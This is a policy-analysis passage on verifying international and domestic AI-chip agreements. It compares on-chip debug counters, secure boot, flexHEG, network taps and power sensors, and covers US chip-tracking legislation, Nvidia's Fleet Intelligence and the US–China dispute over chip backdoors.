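The table covers an operator checking a vendor's chip, a regulator checking an operator with the vendor's help, and a state checking a rival state. The table is an inference from how vendors make and sell accelerators today. The last column assumes the inspected state runs chips from its own firms.

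| | Operator checks vendor | Regulator checks operator | State checks rival state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Vendor | Vendor | Firms in the inspected state |
| Trace unit and counters | Vendor designs them, operator switches them on | Vendor designs them, operator normally switches them on | Firms in the inspected state |
| Firmware | Vendor writes and signs it | Vendor writes and signs it, operator installs it | Firms in the inspected state |
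| Keys | Vendor | Vendor | Firms in the inspected state, unless both sides replace them |
| Reference model | Operator, from its own runs and the vendor's documents | Regulator, from the program the operator declares | Inspecting state, from the declared program and the other side's specifications |
| Who could falsify the result | Vendor or foundry | Operator, if the evidence passes through its software; vendor, if it sides with the operator | Inspected state, at every stage |

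Verification is easiest for the operator, which owns the machine, can run any program on it as often as it likes, and has no reason to fake the results. If the operator suspects that the matrix engines return wrong products, it can recompute a sample on another vendor's processors, for instance with an emulator like Cankaya's. Once this confirms a fault, the trace helps locate it. Trace is less useful against a Trojan that copies data without changing the results, because the vendor also designs the trace unit. The operator would probably learn more by monitoring traffic on the cables that leave the server.

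A regulator depends on the chip's operator and its vendor, and both have mixed motives. The operator may want to hide a training run. The vendor wants to keep the operator as a customer, but it also needs export licences and can be penalised. If the chip signed its own counter totals, the operator could no longer alter them on their way to the regulator, which would then have to worry mainly about the vendor. A government can pressure a vendor in its own country by demanding design documents, questioning engineers under oath and prosecuting false statements. The United States can do this with Nvidia, but most other governments that might want to regulate AI chips cannot.

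In an agreement between rival states, the inspected chip's designer, manufacturer, cloud provider and user may all be colluding under government direction. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) plan for this case in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. The design by Basak and colleagues assumes no collusion, which would not hold here.

Both states have reason to be suspicious if the inspected state uses the inspecting state's chips, as when a Chinese firm runs Nvidia GPUs. The inspecting state may trust the design, but the inspected state holds the hardware and could tamper with it. Meanwhile, the inspected state has to wonder what else the chip reports.

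### On-chip verification in the governance literature

Baker and colleagues drew on earlier research and 18 expert interviews to work out how states could check compliance with rules on AI projects that use thousands of chips for months. They describe six largely independent "layers" of verification. One uses features built into the AI chips, two use devices attached from outside, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

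The on-chip layer begins with secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved firmware and system software. That software would watch the workload and sign certificates stating, for example, that a model came from particular code and data. An operator might delete a certificate that reflected badly on it, so the chip would also keep a tamper-resistant count of how many it had issued. The inspectors could also compare the total computing time on the certificates with the time the chips were running.

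This layer would give inspectors the most direct view of what the chips do, but Baker and colleagues consider its security problems severe and unsolved. They list six problems, and the last column of the table gives an inference about how each applies to debug hardware.

| Challenge | Evidence or explanation | Consequence for trace and counters |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed track record | In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module | Keys that sign a trace could leak as well |
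| Weak security practices | Leading AI chips lack a region that does nothing but security, and firms rarely invite leading outside experts to attack their designs | Vendors built trace for cooperative developers and had little reason to harden it |
| Performance against security | Buyers reward speed and early release | A complete trace may slow the workload |
| Untrusted suppliers | The verifier may distrust both designer and factory | The core and its trace unit usually share a designer |
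| Untrusted surroundings | The inspected party has the chip in its own building | It can change filters or interfere with the output |
| No repair after manufacture | Firmware updates fix only some flaws | A trace unit that misses an event will go on missing it |

Replacing GPUs instead of repairing them could be very expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and they cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone.

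They also discuss what to do when the verifier distrusts the designer:

- The designer normally has the authority to sign firmware updates. The two sides would have to revoke its keys and generate new ones.
- Inspectors could take a random sample of chips, strip off the layers one at a time and scan each with an electron microscope, to see whether the chip matches its claimed design. Advanced chips can have up to 100 layers, but inspectors could save time by using a separate copy of the chip for each. They would also have to search the claimed design itself for backdoors.
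- Attestation needs a reference value for correct firmware. The two sides could produce one together by emulating a correct start-up.
- The designer might state a false speed for the chip, which would spoil any attempt to account for all its operations. Inspectors could compare the chip with known ones or examine its circuits.

If the evidence came from trace units, inspectors would also have to scan those units and the wires that connect them to the cores. Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by scanning only certain components, such as a known security module. This would save less time with trace, because trace circuits are spread throughout the chip.

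*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is more systematic about readiness. It rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale, and several have different ratings for different versions:

- **Currently deployable:** physical inspection, and power monitoring as a coarse check.
- **Near-term:** location checks in software, and attestation that builds on existing commercial features.
- **Requires research and development:** on-chip counting of operations, flexHEG (a separate secure processor, described below), proofs of how a developer trained a model, and attestation strong enough to resist a state.
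- **Speculative:** training runs that start only when several parties have signed, a relative of the shared unlocking of debug hardware.

The ratings place most of the mechanisms that a treaty between rivals would need among the least mature. This is plausible, though the ratings come from one researcher's reading of the literature rather than from a panel of engineers.

The same paper comes closest to the idea of using debug hardware. It considers adapting the H100's existing counters the cheapest way to measure computation but the weakest against an adversary, because the counters are accessible through firmware and were designed for debugging. It suggests repurposed counters for domestic regulation with cooperative providers, and a separate processor in a sealed enclosure for international agreements. These suggestions fit the table of cases above fairly well.

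In the other recent taxonomy, *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how small a facility can become before each kind of enforcement stops working. They divide the task into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones. They rate methods of finding hidden chips at four facility sizes but include no scale of readiness. On-chip mechanisms help only with monitoring known chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that monitoring to succeed, because inspectors who remained unsure could have the whole facility's power cut. They do not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

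None of these three works includes trace units or JTAG among its mechanisms. Baker and colleagues describe chips that log "traces of their activities", but they mean records kept by trusted system software. In a footnote, they say that a verifier who trusts a chip's performance counters doesn't need external sensors to determine how much computing took place. The idea that hardware trace could verify compliance with AI rules is therefore an inference from the processor experiments, and nobody has yet developed it into a governance proposal.

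### Checking from outside the chip

Researchers have proposed outside devices mainly because an AI chip that verifies itself must also run AI workloads, and tightening its security can delay the chip or make it slower. A separate device can be simple and slow, and both sides can inspect it before installation.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) are a proposal to add a "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip and enclose both in a tamper-proof case. The guarantee processor monitors the instructions and data that pass to and from the AI chip. It can count operations, keep hashes of training data and sign the results. If someone opens the case, the device erases its secrets and may blow fuses that disable the chip. Like Ghosh's Sentry, the guarantee processor sits between a processor and the outside world, but it does not recompute every instruction.

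The designers of flexHEG recommend making the security circuits open source so that anyone can study them. They are confident that some version will work, but expect strong physical security to take several years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that nobody has fabricated the design or tested it against physical attack, and that nobody yet knows how much speed is lost by passing all the chip's traffic through another processor.

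A network tap copies some of the data that travel between chips or servers. Baker and colleagues consider taps on individual chips very difficult, because the links carry terabytes per second, Nvidia's links are proprietary, and the memory sits in the same package as the chip. Taps between servers are easier but show less. At about 100 GB per second, such a tap would still fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to keep only random samples.

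The samples would include kernels, and inspectors could rerun some of them on a secured computer to check whether each instruction works as the vendor documents it. They would then have to show that the cluster ran the declared program and nothing else, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem. Also, if the chips encrypt their links, as in Nvidia's confidential mode, the tap records only unreadable data unless the operator gives the keys to a computer that both sides control.

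Power sensors provide much less detail. An inspector with a good model of the declared workload could look for jobs that take too long, chips that draw more power than the job needs, or an unusual pattern of power use over time. If an operator reports that a job that should take 40 hours took 50, the extra ten hours might be due to inefficiency or undeclared work. An operator could exploit this doubt by deliberately declaring a wasteful program. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power monitoring misclassifies other work as AI training.

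| Method | Whom the verifier must trust | Use with existing chips | Detail | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace units and counters | Vendor, and whoever handles the output | Yes, where the vendor included them | From single instructions to hourly totals | Available to developers, not hardened against operators |
| Secure boot and Confidential Computing | Vendor and holders of its keys | Partly, but weak chips may need replacing | Code, data and models | Commercial versions exist, but not for hostile states |
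| flexHEG | Makers of the extra processor and enclosure | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Instructions and data entering or leaving the chip | Design stage |
| Network taps | Makers of the taps | Yes, between servers | Samples of data and kernels | Analysis still unsolved |
| Power sensors | Makers of the sensors | Yes | Total activity and rough type of work | Coarse monitoring possible now |

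Taps and sensors carry their own espionage risk because the inspected state must let foreign equipment into its data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest identical open designs for all parties, random tear-downs, and strict limits on what the devices can transmit.

An outside device could also test the vendor's counters. If a GPU's counters show 50 terabytes sent to other servers in an hour and a network tap shows 80, the counters are wrong or incomplete. A match would prove less, because a dishonest vendor could report the network traffic correctly and falsify only the number of arithmetic operations. Power measurements would limit how far the vendor could falsify that number, though probably not very tightly. Nobody appears to have tested this cross-check.

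### What US law and Nvidia's software cover

US legislation has concentrated on where chips are, which is a much simpler claim than what they compute. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism that can show whether someone has diverted them. In June 2026 the bill's sponsor, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version with the following provisions:

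- The Commerce Department would assess possible mechanisms and report to Congress within 210 days, propose rules within 270 days, and issue the final rule within a year.
- A mechanism could be software, firmware or hardware, but also a periodic audit on site.
- The final rule could require firms to report signs of tampering.
- The Act would not direct the department to require kill switches, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. It would not apply to chips in the United States.
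- Annual reviews, starting two years after enactment, could lead to stronger requirements.

Existing counters and trace units are compatible with this text because they need no new silicon, but the text does not require evidence about workloads. The later reviews would cover methods to prevent "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips, and a future administration might read that as allowing for such evidence, though this is speculative. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that an earlier committee version would cost the federal government about $12 million through 2031, subject to appropriations.

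The bill has since become part of the negotiations over the annual defence act. In November, the Senate's version of the act included it and two related bills, one on chip exports and one on chipmaking equipment, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had not endorsed them. In early December, Maggie Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders and the last committee chairman had agreed to include all three in the final package, which Congress had not yet passed.

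An industry group that includes Nvidia has called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The usual proposal is fairly simple, as the researcher Erich Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, a signal at the speed of light could have covered at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

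Nvidia now has its own system, Fleet Intelligence. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source agent that reads measurements from the customer's servers and sends them to an Nvidia cloud service. It supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, with cryptographic attestation on the last two. The software was optional at first, and Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that smugglers could decline to install it.

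Nvidia has since made the software harder to decline. It first required cloud providers in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted official partner status, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November 2026 it announced that all "neoclouds" (firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to deploy the software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also plans physical inspections but has not disclosed penalties for customers who do not comply.

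The system covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about 0.5 percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide in the count that Koopmanschap and Barten use. Its measurements include GPU utilisation, memory bandwidth and traffic between chips, so the vendor already collects some of the evidence that a regulator checking workloads would want. However, the operator could alter the agent's reports even if the GPU passes attestation.

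A chip's location also does not show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent GPUs in another country without importing any. The US Commerce Department introduced a rule against some of this remote access in November 2026. Counters and trace would not identify the user either, because the same kernel produces the same events for any customer. The regulator would need the provider's customer records.

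### The dispute over backdoors

Demands that American chips transmit information about themselves have alarmed the Chinese government. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a GPU designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips, and American AI experts who, it said, had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It asked Nvidia for supporting documents but published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

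Nvidia denied that its chips have any built-in means of remote control. In a company blog post on 5 August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that chips should not contain kill switches or backdoors, because attackers would find and use them. He distinguished these from diagnostic and monitoring software that customers knowingly install.

Fleet Intelligence follows this distinction in part. Jacobs reports that the software cannot disable a GPU or change its behaviour, and that customers can audit the code. But a neocloud that must install it now has little choice, and the Chinese government could reasonably cite the new requirement as a reason for its concern.

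The public statements, including Nvidia's denial, cannot settle whether a backdoor exists, and an outside buyer does not have the full design to examine. Software tests would probably miss a well-hidden trigger, for the reasons that Waksman and Sethumadhavan give.

Debug hardware makes the argument harder. A JTAG port that lets someone halt a core and read its memory can do much of what people fear from a backdoor, even if its designers only wanted to find bugs. A proposal to leave such a port open for inspectors would therefore meet strong resistance in China, and equally strong resistance in Washington if the chips came from Huawei. Read-only counters would be easier to defend. The two sides might accept circuits that can send out agreed totals but cannot receive commands over a network, provided each side could examine a sample of the chips. This is also an inference.

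### Arguments for and against debug hardware

Debug hardware is attractive mainly because much of it is already in place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop new on-chip mechanisms, and another four years before enough chips contain them. Counters could provide some evidence in the meantime, with no new core design. They also count operations directly, while a power sensor provides only indirect evidence of them.

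The advantage of using existing counters is limited, because a regulator also needs signed totals, protected settings and a way to read the counters while confidential mode is on. Firmware updates might supply these on recent GPUs, which already have signing keys and secure boot. A signed trace of individual instructions would probably need new silicon. That would put it on roughly equal terms with flexHEG, which has the advantage that the AI vendor does not have to build it.

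A verifier who relies on debug hardware has to trust the vendor. This may be acceptable for a domestic regulator. The vendor risks prosecution if it falsifies counter readings, and many engineers would have to know about the fraud, any of whom could report it. The regulator could also compare the readings with power and network measurements. This arrangement works poorly between rival states, because the government that would prosecute the vendor may have ordered the fraud. Physically examining randomly chosen chips would help, but if inspectors have to strip chips down and check the whole design anyway, debug hardware no longer saves much effort.

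Operators worry that verification would expose their models, and vendors worry about their chip designs. Counter totals or a yes-or-no verdict would reveal less than a full trace. Other verification methods also expose secrets, and a network tap may expose more than a counter does because it copies the data itself. Vendors would have to disclose how their trace units work before anyone could rely on them. Baker and colleagues think such disclosures may harm vendors less than they expect, partly because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading chip designs, though vendors are unlikely to find that argument persuasive.

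Inspectors could analyse sensitive records on a small cluster that both sides guard. The inspecting state would supply and secure the computers, while the inspected state would control what leaves the building. This would protect traces and data collected by a tap equally well, so secrecy is probably not a decisive reason to prefer one over the other.

*Undeclared chips.* A trace unit can report only on a chip the verifier knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden chips the weakest point of any agreement. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the count they use, researchers have traced 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect researchers could trace much of the rest with more work, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

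Finding the buildings is harder than finding the owners. Satellites can usually spot a facility with about 10,000 H100-class chips, because it draws some 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. With 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel. With 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container. These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the facility, and the 10,000-chip limit rests on a single open study. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

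A facility with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, would reach the former US executive order on AI's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 116 days, while one with 1,000 such chips would need more than three years.

Defenders of debug hardware can reply that flexHEG, taps and power sensors also miss any chip they aren't installed on. Either way, an agreement would need other methods to find those chips, such as registers that track each chip from the factory, inspections and whistleblowers. The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay people who report illegal chip exports between 10 and 30 percent of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The House still has to vote on it.

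Reliable counters on the declared chips might also help inspectors detect hidden ones. If a country's developers released a model that experts thought had needed 10²⁶ operations, and all the declared chips together had recorded only half as many, inspectors would have a reason to look for hidden chips. The developers could answer that they had found a more efficient way to train, which would be hard to disprove because algorithms are improving so fast.
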